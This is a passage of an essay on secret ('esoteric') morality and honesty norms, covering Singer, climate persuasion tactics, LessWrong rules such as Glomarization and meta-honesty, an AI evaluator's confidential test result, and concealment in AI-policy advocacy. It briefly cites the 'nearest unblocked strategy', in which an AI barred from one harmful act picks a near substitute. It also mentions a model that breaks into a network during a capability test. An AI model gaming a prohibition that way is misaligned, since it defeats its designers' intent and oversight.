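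The philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks most objections to esoteric moral theories fail and offers a different one. Any moral theory burdens some people and benefits others. Whether a burden is reasonable depends partly on what it is like to bear, and the person bearing it has evidence about this that nobody else can fully reconstruct. Cholbi compares this to becoming a parent, which people without children cannot adequately value in advance. Insiders who never consult the people they burden therefore lack evidence they need to justify the theory.

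Insiders could ask people about their burdens without revealing the theory. Cholbi answers that once insiders admit that outsiders' judgments count on this point, they have little reason to ignore those judgments on other points. This step is weaker, because a person can know her own pain best and still judge moral theory poorly. But the point about burdens also applies to single acts, since only the surgeon's patient could have told her what those years were worth to him.

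The philosopher Ben Eggleston argues that nearly every moral theory includes some duty to avert disasters, and so might require people to stop reasoning with the theory in an emergency. Cholbi replies that everyone could discuss and accept such an exception in advance, as a constitution can let a president suspend some of its provisions. Such a public rule for emergencies would not justify someone who decides alone that the emergency has arrived and tells nobody.

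### Singer's ten percent

Singer has defended secret exceptions in print, and he has had to answer the charge that he uses them himself. The economist Bryan Caplan debated him and noticed that he asked people to give about 10% of their income, though he had argued in his early work that they should give far more. Caplan thought Singer never explained the change, and suspected that he still held the old view but hid it because it put listeners off. After a reader sent him the paper on secrecy, Caplan concluded that Singer was almost certainly feigning moderation for the greater good.

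Walker asked Singer about this, joking that Singer could wink if he meant the opposite of his answer. Singer agreed that the 10% standard is an example of esoteric morality, assuming it raises more money than a stricter one would. He said he would acknowledge this to anyone who thought it through and asked why they shouldn't give 20% or 40%. He added that he had not endorsed the 10% figure for some years. His book *The Life You Can Save* has a sliding scale that starts well below 10% and rises to a third of income for very high earners, and he thinks the very wealthy should give more.

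Singer conceded that the standard works as Caplan described but denied that he was still promoting it. He had already published his reasoning in *One World* (2002), where he wrote that if advocating a very demanding morality has worse results than advocating a milder one, we ought to advocate the milder one. The same passage appears in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*.

Asking for 10% is not a lie, but it misleads people who conclude that morality requires no more of them. Singer's readiness to explain makes it much milder than Plato's myth, though the explanation helps only people who think to ask. Singer has told people when he would conceal his views, and an esoteric moralist might give Walker the same frank answers, so nothing Singer says can fully clear him. Caplan cannot prove his charge either, because Singer's willingness to conceal a view under certain conditions does not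 show that he was doing so in their debate.

### Exaggerated duties in climate ethics

Singer's public standard understates what he thinks people owe, whereas Voiron and Puumala (2025) propose in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism* that consequentialists should sometimes overstate it. One person's emissions may make no expected difference to the harm from climate change. If so, a theory that judges each act by its results gives that person no reason to skip a flight, even though the same reasoning by everyone would cause enormous harm. Voiron and Puumala take no position on whether one person's emissions are harmless. They argue that many people believe they are, that others are unmoved by such small effects, and that both groups might do more if they thought they had a duty to act regardless of the difference it made.

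They suggest three tactics. A consequentialist can promote "faux principles", such as the claim that personal integrity requires low emissions, even though she values integrity only for its results. She can exaggerate a principle she does hold. Or she can refrain from criticizing people who argue for stricter duties on grounds she rejects. The potential gain is real but limited. The average French carbon footprint was 10.8 tonnes in 2017, and changes such as driving less and eating plants could cut it by an estimated 2.8 tonnes.

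Voiron and Puumala forbid lying about facts, especially climate facts, because it could damage trust in science. They also say researchers should not use the tactics in their work at all. But their example of exaggeration comes close to lying about facts. Some philosophers estimate that an average American's emissions will cause the death or great suffering of two future people. Voiron and Puumala are persuaded by the criticism that this estimate treats a harm spread across a vast number of emitters as though one person caused it, but they still suggest giving the public the simple estimate. How much harm a person causes is at least partly a question of fact, so listeners could form a false belief about the world as well as about their duties.

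Voiron and Puumala expect the tactics to survive publicity because listeners cannot tell a faux principle from a sincere one. But this also gives listeners who know of the tactics some reason to doubt people who talk about integrity and mean it. Voiron and Puumala admit that their view might also permit a campaigner to urge everyone to cut emissions and then fly secretly to a distant island. If someone caught her, they say, trust in experts generally might suffer. They call the approach a complementary tool and think political change should take priority where it works better.

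### When nobody can check

Even on its defenders' terms, a secret exception is right only if the insiders' judgment leads to better results than following the public rule, and if the secret lasts. Hospitals would lose patients whenever the surgeon's act became known, even twenty years later. There must also be nobody who could review the decision without spoiling it. If the general can consult a military judge in confidence, he should, because the judge may know of other pardons or see that the general is fond of this soldier. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reasons for openness support using whatever outside scrutiny is available.

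But without a check, nobody can verify that the insiders are reliable. The general may be sure that he judges such cases well, but a bad judge would be sure too. He cannot compare his record with anyone else's, and he has destroyed the file that would let a successor make the comparison. The one or two people who know are people he chose because he trusts them. If his pardon damages morale in a unit he never visits, nobody there can connect the damage with his decision.

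Walker asked Singer for an example of a noble lie that had worked. Singer couldn't think of one on the spot, though he was sure that some existed, and Walker suggested that the successful ones may have stayed hidden. If so, the public record makes secret exceptions look worse than they are, but an insider still has no known successes to compare with her own plan.

Insiders have to give up some secrecy to make their judgment easier to check. The general could leave a sealed record for historians to open in fifty years, who might find that he and others like him had judged well. But soldiers would then learn that generals sometimes pardon deserters in secret, and a father thinking of deserting would have a reason to expect mercy.

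## Honesty rules for people who must sometimes keep secrets

Many people acquire secrets by signing a contract. Consider a man whose firm tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. An AI company hires the firm to find out whether a new model can break into a corporate network without human help, on condition that he keeps the result confidential. The model breaks in, which counts as failing the test. A week later, a journalist asks him whether the model failed.

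Writers in the rationalist community, the people around LessWrong who try to improve their own reasoning, have proposed several honesty rules for people who must sometimes keep secrets. They wanted rules that a person could announce in advance, so that others would know how far to trust him even while he kept a secret from them.

### Never saying anything false

The simplest rule is to say nothing false. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Meta-Honesty*, calls this the wizard's code, after an Ursula Le Guin novel in which a wizard may keep the truth to himself or tell it in subtle ways, but whatever he says is true. The code forbids a person from saying something he believes is literally false when his listeners will probably go on thinking he believes it, so it allows jokes and quotations.

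Yudkowsky grew up with this code and still values it. People who have watched someone keep it for years can take that person's plain statements more seriously than an ordinary person's. Checking each sentence for literal truth also teaches speakers to notice their own half-truths. Yudkowsky thinks the code is good for the soul, or at least for his.

But he had never recommended it to anyone, because questions like "How are you?" make it hard to follow. A person who is not fine has to come up with something true and unalarming, such as "Getting along", and only people who are quick with words can do that all day. The rule is also easier for people who don't depend on strangers for a living. A worse problem is that he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic. He thinks almost everyone who cares about honesty would do the same, so they don't follow the rule "never say anything false"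 either.

He also came to doubt that other people value the code as much as he does. He cites a paper reporting seven experiments with 3,883 people, in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while their listeners often thought the reverse. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's point that people treat their own norms as obvious and assume everybody shares them. Two honest people can have different exceptions in mind and find out only when one accuses the other of lying.

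### Refusing to confirm or deny

The evaluator can keep the wizard's code by declining to answer, but a refusal can give the secret away. The CIA faced this problem after it discovered a Soviet submarine on the ocean floor in 1968. As Koningisor (2021) recounts in *Secrecy Creep*, the agency built a ship, the Glomar Explorer, to raise the submarine, with the cover story that the billionaire Howard Hughes wanted to mine manganese from the seabed. When a journalist later asked for records of its efforts to keep the project out of the press, the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any. Lawyers still call this a Glomar response.

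Rationalists use "Glomarization" for a policy of refusing to confirm or deny, whether or not there is anything to hide. It protects only people who refuse consistently. LessWrong's entry on *consistent glomarization* illustrates this with a witness in court who refuses to say whether she slept with a man in New York or in Chicago, then answers "No" about Miami.

Refusing to answer reveals part of a secret if the person refuses more often when he has something to hide. Suppose an evaluator has something to hide in 10% of the cases people ask him about, and always refuses to discuss those cases. In the other 90%, he usually answers because the news is good and the client is glad for people to hear it, but he refuses 20% of the time. Out of 100 questions, he refuses 28, and he is hiding something in 10 of those. A journalist who knows his habits and hears him refuse should therefore raise her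 estimate that he is hiding something from 10% to about 36%. If he refused half of the harmless questions, her estimate would rise only to about 18%, but he would be withholding 45 answers that he was free to give. If he always refused, her estimate would stay at 10%.

So someone keeping a secret can protect it completely only by withholding every harmless answer too, and the public loses some of those answers. Koningisor asks whether the Pennsylvania State Police should be able to attach a Glomar response to every reply to a public records request. A police force that did so would give nothing away, but citizens with routine requests would also learn less.

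Yudkowsky thinks it is impossible in ordinary life, even in principle, to be fully consistent about refusing to answer questions. Suppose he spent last night hiding a marijuana seller from federal agents and a friend casually asks what he was doing. He can refuse safely only if he also refuses after every night he stayed at home, since otherwise his refusal would suggest he had something to hide. He calls this protecting his counterfactual selves, the versions of himself who, for all the listener knows, could be the real one. Those selves might want to hide so many things that he could never answer any question.

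Glomarizing about everything also fails in practice, because federal agents at the door will not know that the speaker always talks like this. The Gestapo would search the attic. Yudkowsky therefore keeps Glomarization for narrow subjects where listeners understand the reason for it, such as whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons or who wrote an anonymous story. Test results under contract are one such subject.

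Others have tried to make the wider policy workable. *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* (2020) proposes adding a clause to everyday answers, such as "I went to bed early, or I don't want to tell you." If the clause were instead "or I did something I don't want to tell you about", a friend who learned that the speaker had been up late would know the speaker had done something secret. Close friends could agree to treat the first clause as implied in every statement about their lives.

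Commenters on the post also discussed rolling a die to decide when to be unreliable. One pointed out that if the speaker has something to hide one time in ten, and refuses to give a harmless answer only one time in a hundred, a refusal raises the listener's estimate that the speaker is hiding something to about 92%. To prevent this, random refusals would have to be about as common as real ones, and then the speaker would be refusing constantly again. Another commenter objected that people can't give much weight to the word of someone who sometimes lets a die decide whether to lie.

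A person can at least show that he adopted his policy before he was asked the question. *Glomarization FAQ* (2023) was written mainly as a dated public record, so that anyone who later heard "I refuse to confirm or deny that" could see that it was not an excuse made up on the spot. This helps with listeners who don't know the habit, if they have time to read the post, but it doesn't reduce the number of harmless questions he must refuse. *Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing* argues that a person who wants to keep private matters private and never deceive anyone must refuse with perfect consistency, even when the answer is harmless, and that this is impossible for people who want normal conversations.

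### Being honest about when one would lie

Yudkowsky's code of meta-honesty allows a little dishonesty, in a way that others can know about beforehand. Its rule for ordinary speech is "Don't lie when a normal highly honest person wouldn't." People must also answer honestly when asked in which hypothetical circumstances they would lie or mislead, and with absolute honesty if asked under the code. They must try to give a frank and accurate picture, and must never swear that they wouldn't lie in a situation where they would.

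Yudkowsky warns in capital letters that his rule does not make it acceptable to lie so long as one admits it when asked. He says a person should lie only when they would publicly defend the lie as one that even an unusually honest person ought to tell. This standard comes close to the publicity condition and rules out most of the lies Sidgwick allowed. Sidgwick's exceptions do harm once people hear of them, whereas Yudkowsky's friends can all know, without harm, that he would lie to the Gestapo.

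Someone who knows the exceptions can work out what an answer is evidence for. If Yudkowsky tells such a friend that he stayed at home last night, she can rule out a trip to the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that. She can also rule out a secret date, because he would have said that he couldn't tell her. But his answer gives her no evidence about whether he was hiding a fugitive, because he would lie about that. He admits that a lie the exceptions allow is still deception, since even a friend who has discussed the code with him won't always have them in mind. He therefore wants to be able to defend each lie to someone who has never heard of meta-honesty.

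People can use questions about honesty to uncover a secret. If a Gestapo officer asked a man whether he would lie about Jews in his attic, a frank answer might get them killed. Yudkowsky therefore forbids using such questions to extract particular facts. The person answering may say that a question is too "object-level", meaning too close to the facts, or answer a more abstract version of it, and he should do so even when he has nothing to hide. He can also say that he "irrevocably worries" that the questions would put pressure on someone with a secret. This ends the conversation about honesty, and if the questioner keeps pressing, he may lie. Until he says this, he may never lie about when he would lie. If someone asks whether he thinks the conversation is keeping to these rules, he must answer truthfully and without evasion.

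The rule for ordinary speech is enough to decide how the evaluator should answer the journalist. A highly honest person would not lie to her to protect a commercial contract, since nobody's life depends on it and journalists are used to people who can't comment. So the evaluator may not say that the model passed. He can say "I don't discuss test results," which protects the secret if he would have said the same after a pass.

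Suppose she then asks, under the code, whether he would ever tell a journalist that a model had passed when it had failed. He says no, he would refuse to answer. She now knows she can rely on any result he announces, but she has learned nothing about this model, because he would give her the same reply whether it had passed or failed.

Her next question is harder: "If this model had passed, would you be refusing to tell me?" If he refuses to discuss any result, he can say yes. If he usually reveals good results, an honest answer would tell her that the model failed. She is still asking for the result, though hypothetically, so he should tell her that the question is too object-level, and give the same answer when a model has passed.

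She might also ask whether any result would be bad enough to make him break the agreement. He could truthfully say that he would go to the authorities if the company were about to release something likely to kill people. That would help her decide how far to trust him. But each week he stayed quiet after that would also be evidence that this result was not that bad.

Yudkowsky's sample answers are hesitant and depend on who needs to know. In one, he considers whether he would lie to hide it if he had robbed a bank during a temporary schizophrenic breakdown. He says he might conceal the robbery from the public if the alternative were the ruin of his work. But he would tell the people whose dealings with him depended on his never having another breakdown, and he would give up certain positions of trust. By the same reasoning, the evaluator's colleagues have a better claim than the journalist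 to know when the evaluator would keep quiet.

One commenter on *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* wrote that in their culture, people who really want to hide something lie directly, in whatever way moves attention elsewhere. Anyone with that policy has the same reason to lie about the policy itself. Yudkowsky answers this in a dialogue where Dumbledore asks Harry Potter whether he would misstate his standards to someone he had come to consider an enemy. Harry says no, because then even his friends could never rely on his account. They would have to worry that he secretly considered them enemies. This is a good reason to allow no hidden exceptions to a promise to be honest about one's standards. It doesn't show that a particular speaker keeps the promise, since a practiced liar could say the same thing.

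### Misleading people with true sentences

Zack Davis objected that all this effort went into the wrong problem. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases*, Davis (2019) points out that "Is this statement literally true?" can mean either that it is true as the audience will understand it or that it is true on some possible reading. The second test is easier to pass and rules out very little. Davis could not remember when he had last told an unambiguous lie, but he thinks everybody shapes what they say for purposes other than informing people.

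Davis borrows an idea from AI alignment, the nearest unblocked strategy. If designers forbid a happiness-maximizing AI from giving people heroin, it will give them cocaine. Likewise, a person with strong reasons to deceive and a rule only against lying will become good at deceiving without lying, and may congratulate himself on his honesty. In Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, a government institute tries to discredit a new alloy by announcing that a sudden fissure might appear after heavy use, and that nobody can entirely discount an unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines the scientist who drafted this checking that each sentence is literally true and finding nothing wrong.

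The evaluator might face the same temptation. Suppose the agreement lets the client publish a one-page summary, and the client wants it to be reassuring. He could write that the model did not complete the attack within the allotted hour, without mentioning that it finished in seventy minutes. He could add that no real network was harmed, though none could have been, because the test used a simulated one. He would have kept the wizard's code, but readers would think that the model had passed.

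People can also defeat a promise of secrecy by interpreting it loosely. Davis describes someone who promises not to share the content of a conversation, then decides that the promise covers only the exact words, so a paraphrase from an anonymous source is allowed. An evaluator who promised not to share the report might likewise feel free to tell the journalist its gist.

Davis grants that a rule against lying is most valuable between enemies, since an opponent who can only select damaging truths does less harm than one who can invent them. But a theory of when outright lies are acceptable does little to address other kinds of deception, and Davis admits to having nothing better to offer. Yudkowsky thinks that checking sentences for literal truth makes people more honest with themselves, while Davis thinks it may train them to mislead. Both are guessing about psychology without data.

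Meta-honesty demands more than literal truth, and it rules out the summary because an unusually honest person would not write it. The journalist could also ask the evaluator whether he would ever write something misleading to please a client, and he would have to answer honestly. But that helps only if people ask, and they rarely do. In *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025), the LessWrong user GradientDissenter could recall only one somewhat important occasion in four years when somebody seriously wanted to know when GradientDissenter would lie. Others who asked treated it like a game of truth or dare.

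GradientDissenter found the practice useful mainly as a discipline. They stopped inventing excuses for being late and pretending to have heard of things. On about four occasions somebody clearly took their word more seriously because of the policy, but GradientDissenter would have paid less than a thousand dollars for all the benefits they knew of. They also found it hard to predict their own behavior, since it is easy to say you would never lie about something until you have. To be safe they often gave noncommittal answers, which made the policy less informative. They describe their life as humdrum, and someone with a secret that journalists want might get more from the code, or find it harder to keep. Other people's doubts about GradientDissenter's competence or knowledge held them back more often than doubts about their honesty. A legislator who hears a warning about AI may likewise think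 the speaker sincere but mistaken.

Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, calls meta-honesty a good extension of ordinary honesty but thinks it is too hard to understand to serve as a group's shared norm. He and his friends had to read Yudkowsky's essay several times. At first he thought it said that people could lie as long as they were open about it, which is the misreading Yudkowsky had feared.

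Pace imagines a quarrel in which one person accuses another of lying, and the accused replies that he is meta-honest. Asked whether he would lie in a similar case, he says the question is too object-level. The accuser takes this for evasion, and each thinks the other has broken a rule, when they only disagree about what the rule means. Pace suggests that anyone invited to follow meta-honesty should be free to drop the word and spell out what they will do. The evaluator should certainly do this, since the journalist has probably never heard of the essay.

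A commenter on the review pointed out that someone could follow one half of the rule without the other. An evaluator who admitted that he would certify any model for enough money would be perfectly honest about his standards. Pace replied that meta-honesty is a variant of extreme honesty, so someone who lies freely and sees nothing wrong with it is not practicing it. Pace is right as a reading of Yudkowsky, but the corrupt evaluator's customers would still benefit from his frankness.

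### Telling people what kind of thing is missing

A different approach is to manage people's expectations so that they don't need to ask. *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* (Messinger and Critch, 2022) compares a person or an organization to an onion. People who get closer see deeper layers, and each layer should hide what is beneath it without misleading anyone about it. They may learn new facts, but the type of fact should not shock them. For example, someone who says he keeps his health private passes the test if he turns out to have gout, but fails if he turns out to deal cocaine, because he didn't say that he also keeps crimes private.

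Whether a person passes depends on what others already assume. A commenter objected to the cocaine example, arguing that everybody expects criminals to keep quiet about their crimes. In the evaluator's case, other testers may all know that clients control the results, while newspaper readers assume that a tester who found something dangerous would tell them.

Critch, who devised the test, says he has used it since 2008 without telling a lie. Messinger uses it more modestly, to ask what would shock an outsider and then prevent the shock. She suspects that focusing on integrity can reveal that there is a secret, unless the speaker is very skilled. For information that is dangerous to spread, one commenter suggested saying "by default, I won't tell you things I think will make you worse off." Another found this patronizing and said it gives people no idea what to expect. If the evaluator says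 only that he withholds whatever would be harmful, people are unlikely to guess that this includes a client's bad results.

*Deep Honesty* (2024), by three anonymous writers, is about how a person chooses what to say, whereas the onion test is about what he hides. They call avoiding known falsehoods "shallow honesty". A shallowly honest person may still choose which truths to tell based on the reaction he wants, so listeners have to work out what he really thinks. A deeply honest person explains what he believes and leaves the reaction to them. In one example, which is close to the dispute over what AI policy staff should reveal, a person looks for the message that will make audiences most worried about AI risk instead of the one that best explains his own worry.

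They give practical reasons for this. Someone who picks the most promising of several messages tends to overestimate its effect, which is the winner's curse again. Listeners also know things the speaker doesn't, but they can use that knowledge only if he tells them what he thinks. For example, a manager who hears about a problem early may know a way around it.

They don't recommend deep honesty everywhere. It doesn't require telling people everything, and they think it reasonable to refuse to help someone who wants information in order to do harm. A person who holds back should say so, by warning that he is biased, simplifying or avoiding a topic. The writers do this themselves, explaining in a footnote that signing the essay might look like a bid for readers' trust. They also admit that honesty can cause trouble for the honest person. One of them more or less went through half an hour of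 questioning by border officials after mentioning a conference on AI risk. A commenter added that honest applicants for funding lose to overconfident ones unless funders reward honesty.

A person can follow all of these rules and still act against their stated beliefs. Habryka (2019), in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, defines integrity as "acting in accordance with your stated beliefs" and treats it as a more advanced form of honesty. It includes saying what rings true to oneself, not merely what one could defend. The drawback is that people who get punished whenever their actions depart from their old principles will be slow to change their minds.

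Habryka thinks that good judgment depends heavily on incentives and that people in power often have bad ones. He thinks it is a mistake to make them answer to the general public. When somebody misunderstands a statement, the organization says less, which leads to more misunderstanding, until a PR department does all the talking. But a small group of like-minded friends may not notice when someone's conduct departs from their principles. He prefers that people in power answer to a small group they trust to examine their actions closely, and that the group work in a way outsiders can see, as auditors and nonprofit boards are supposed to. It is hard to find people who are trusted enough to see confidential files and independent enough to object.

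### What the evaluator may do

On the journalist's original question, every rule allows the evaluator to keep the result secret, and they differ over how he may do it.

| Rule | He may | He may not |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard's code | Refuse, or give a true answer that misleads her | Say that the model passed |
| Glomarization | Refuse to discuss any result | Share the passes and refuse only about failures |
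| Meta-honesty | Refuse, and describe in general terms when he would lie | Lie to protect a contract, or misstate when he would lie |
| Onion test | Keep the result secret, having said that he keeps failures secret | Let her assume that he would report a failure |
| Deep honesty | Say that he is steering around the subject | Pick out true facts to keep her calm |
| Habryka's integrity | Keep the result secret, if that fits the principles he has stated | Say that failed models must stay off the market, then help to sell one |

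The rules differ more clearly if the company launches the model and truthfully advertises that independent experts have tested it. The evaluator hasn't broken the wizard's code, since he has said nothing. Glomarization only requires him to keep refusing to answer. Meta-honesty helps him little, because he has no lie to defend and must work out for himself what an unusually honest person would do.

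Under the onion test, his firm is misleading people unless it has told the public that its clients can suppress bad results. If he wants to be deeply honest, he should tell the client that the advertisement will mislead people. He can also tell the journalist that "tested" does not mean "passed", if he routinely says so about every model. If he has argued in public that a model like this is too dangerous to sell, Habryka's standard requires him to act, perhaps by refusing further work or taking the matter to whoever reviews his firm.

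He might conclude that he has to break the agreement. He could give a regulator the result without telling a lie, but he promised not to, and the company handed over its model because of that promise. His choice would have been easier if, before signing, he had insisted on a clause letting him report a sufficiently dangerous result to the government, and had told people that he works only on those terms. His silence about a model would then be some evidence that he had found nothing so dangerous, and the client would have agreed to that in advance.

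## Hiding beliefs and affiliations in policy work

The evaluator was keeping a client's secret, but people who work on AI policy more often keep quiet about their own beliefs and connections: how likely they think human extinction is, what they would ideally do about it, and which friends and funders they share with others in the field. Most of them say nothing false, but since 2023 people in the AI safety movement have argued over whether that is enough.

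### Why policy staff keep quiet

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ discuss why people in policy work hide their beliefs and affiliations. After moving to Washington, OliviaJ came to sympathize with people she used to criticize. She finds existential risk hard to raise with officials because it takes a long time to explain and is many steps removed from the policy she is recommending.

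An adviser who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% may have only half an hour to persuade a legislator that AI companies should have to report their security tests. She can explain the proposal in five minutes, but to explain why extinction is her reason for it, she has to describe how an AI system could end up with goals nobody intended, why its makers might fail to correct it, and how a reporting rule would help.

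She may also lose his respect. OliviaJ had heard secondhand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after the person brought up existential risk. Other staffers told her the subject wouldn't be well received, but cited no specific evidence. That is weak support for a policy of silence, even if staffers know their own offices.

Others fear that speaking openly about their beliefs could stop a law from passing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and the governor vetoed it. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, reports that a friend who helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been a little weaker. People who reason this way will expect talk of extinction to lose votes. OliviaJ also worries that if advocates engage the public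 too much, other AI issues will crowd out existential risk. She leans toward thinking it is fine to ask people to keep quiet about how powerful AI could become, because officials who learn this may decide to build it faster.

Some people hide their views for less public-spirited reasons. *Holly Elmore's shortform* complains of a "serious courage problem" in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Elmore sees people afraid to go against AI companies, or to lose the "legitimacy" of being associated with them. Others fear they will lose a grant if they criticize a funder. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* argues that people overestimate this danger, and that they should speak up even if they do lose the grant.

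### The charge of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) were much harsher than OliviaJ. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour ran Conjecture, an AI safety company, and had been talking to politicians, investors and others about halting progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task people can.

Their argument starts from the claim that many people in AI safety think that in a saner world all progress toward AGI would already have stopped, and that if it continues there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. These people consider a halt infeasible, so they argue for something milder. They avoid outright lies but keep the stronger view to themselves because it would make officials take them less seriously.

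Leahy and Alfour call this lying. In their view, a person lies by hiding a belief in a way that predictably gives others a false one, whatever the person intends and however it feels. They call it lying for personal gain because the people who do it want influence. They reject the defense that the influence will serve a good cause, arguing that breaking a rule against lying publicly about grave matters requires a stronger reason than a promise to do good things with the power.

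Leahy and Alfour's main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if its safeguards don't match what it finds. They say many safety advocates endorsed these policies loudly but said much less about privately wanting a halt. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that most of the field disagreed with them and thought it acceptable for companies to continue. Amodei had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Christiano founded, called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Alfour singled out Christiano for his silence. He had published his estimates of doom that same year, so they wanted him to say plainly that development should stop.

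They also argue that each person's silence makes it harder for others to speak. Suppose that 100 policy advisers all privately want a halt, and that each would gain 4 points, on some scale of what she cares about, by saying so. An adviser who spoke out alone would lose 10 points through damaged credibility, but that loss shrinks by 0.1 points for every other adviser who has spoken. She would lose overall by going first, but gain by speaking once more than 60 others have. Either general silence or general candor can last, and each adviser who stays quiet keeps everyone else's loss 0.1 points higher than if she had spoken.

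The numbers are invented, but they help explain the remedy Leahy and Alfour propose. They imagine the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, announcing the danger in a press release. Safety staff at AI companies would repeat the message, followed by company leaders who agreed with it. Leahy and Alfour want prominent people to go first because others defer to them.

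The remedy depends on how many people share the belief. If only 30 of the 100 advisers want a halt, each would still lose 7.1 points by saying so after the other 29 had spoken, and would gain only 4. When advisers stay silent, it is hard to know whether 30 or all 100 of them want a halt.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, gives one reason to doubt that everyone who sounds mild about AI risk is hiding their real view. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he responds to Yudkowsky's suspicion that people call the outcome hard to predict because that is acceptable in polite company. Since 2010, Muehlhauser has thought that building superintelligence in roughly today's circumstances would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He becomes more agnostic when he also gives weight to what other people think. He says he differs from Yudkowsky more over how confident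 anyone can be about technology nobody understands yet than over what one can say in public.

Muehlhauser wants people who are sure of doom to argue for it loudly and repeatedly, because he thinks lack of political will is the biggest barrier to reducing the risk. But he credits most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the draft European code of practice for AI models, to dozens of people who worked mostly behind the scenes for years. He helped fund such work, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

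### Arguing for the second-best policy

The most upvoted reply to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying". The commenter granted that hiding one's beliefs this way is misleading and arguably dishonest, but thought that most people would call it a lie by omission at most, and that Leahy and Alfour had won an unfair advantage by making the other side defend a loaded word. Another commenter found the objection pedantic, because it let readers avoid asking whether the field was misleading the public.

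Both have a point. An adviser who omits her wish for a halt has not lied by the narrow definition. But most of the argument, including the part about coordination, still holds if "misleading" replaces "lying". The phrase "for personal gain" is harder to defend. An adviser may want influence only to reduce the risk, and Leahy and Alfour cannot know her motives.

The first commenter's other objection is stronger. Someone can want a $20-an-hour minimum wage and campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That is honest unless they deny wanting $20. Likewise, someone can think a perfect society would stop building AGI and still think responsible scaling policies are the best thing to ask for in ours.

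The comparison with wage campaigns justifies supporting the policy, but not everything people say in support of it. "Fifteen dollars is better than what we have" is true whether or not the speaker would prefer twenty. An adviser who wants a halt can also honestly say that a scaling policy is better than nothing, but she misleads people if she says it offers an acceptable way to continue, since she thinks continuing is reckless. Voters also know that wage campaigners might like more than they ask for, whereas a legislator who hears several AI experts endorse a scaling policy may not know that any of them would prefer a halt unless one tells him.

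### What Habryka and OliviaJ would accept

Habryka and OliviaJ talked partly in response to Leahy and Alfour. They agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but thought the charges of lying and cowardice were inaccurate. OliviaJ went through a list of practices, and Habryka gave his view on most of them.

| Practice | OliviaJ | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out existential risk when it would take too long to explain | Unsure, leans fine | Sympathetic |
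| Saying "some chance of catastrophe" when one thinks it overwhelmingly likely | Dislikes | Objects to deliberate obscurity |
| Playing down one's ties to effective altruism | Dislikes | Objects |
| Not mentioning those ties, and asking others not to | Depends | Objects to the request |
| Asking everyone to avoid the media in case they discredit the cause | Dislikes | Thinks it probably delayed progress |
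| Asking for quiet in case governments speed up AI | Unsure, leans good | Gives no view |

Habryka's sympathy for omission comes from experience. When he explains his work to contractors, they tend to mistake it for something familiar, and some think he runs a web startup. He doesn't think people must correct such misunderstandings in every conversation. But he objects to people in Washington who recruit others from the movement into important posts, ask them to hide how well they know each other, and punish those who talk. He says he heard of this often, but names nobody. He adds that the practice conceals the problems it causes, so outsiders would struggle to find out how common it is.

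OliviaJ found the privacy argument easier to answer. She would not write online about two people dating if they wanted to keep it quiet, and asked herself why ties to effective altruism should be different. She concluded that people keep a relationship private because it is personal, but hide these ties because disclosure would make it harder for them to get things done. Officials might weigh the adviser's recommendations differently if they knew who her friends were, so they have a claim to that information that they don't have to details of her love life.

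She was firmer about people asking others to hide things. A few people working on AI governance told her they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked how they knew each other, and they wanted her to do the same. She felt sad and frustrated, because they would see her as letting them down if she told the truth.

Habryka accepts some concealment of this kind. He would help friends hide from an authoritarian government, or keep quiet about a friend being gay where society was hostile. OliviaJ suggested that policy staff might claim a similar excuse because effective altruism carries a stigma. She thought outsiders were wrong to see effective altruism as a front for selfish billionaires, but that it was fair to point to conflicts of interest with AI companies.

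Under Habryka's test, a person may hide something only if she seriously expects others to do something quite unreasonable if they find out. Having considered their concerns and found them mistaken isn't enough. He thinks effective altruists lost the benefit of the doubt in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's leading donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. After the collapse, Habryka argues, the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. The person with the secret still judges how unreasonable others would be, and she has an interest in concluding that they would be. But the test does distinguish a man whose neighbors might attack him from an adviser whose legislator might discount her advice.

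OliviaJ also describes a fault she calls the missing mood, which isn't exactly concealment. A typical statement on AI policy mentions immense potential and immense risks, the danger that China might misuse AI or that it might get out of control, and the need to balance innovation and safety. An adviser could believe all of it, but it doesn't sound like someone who thinks everybody might die. OliviaJ doubts that officials who put "catastrophic risk" in a press release have taken in a 10% chance of doom. She wouldn't call such statements lies, and she admits that sounding grave can get a person ridiculed.

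Habryka and OliviaJ also criticized the accusers, Leahy and Alfour. Habryka alleges that Alfour pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because public criticism made diplomacy with the company harder. OliviaJ, who worked at Conjecture for about half a year, heard a somewhat different account from people there, but she too thought Conjecture often left things out knowing that this would mislead people. If all this is true, Leahy and Alfour could still be right about policy staff, but it would suggest that they faced the temptation they describe too.

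### Soares's case for courage

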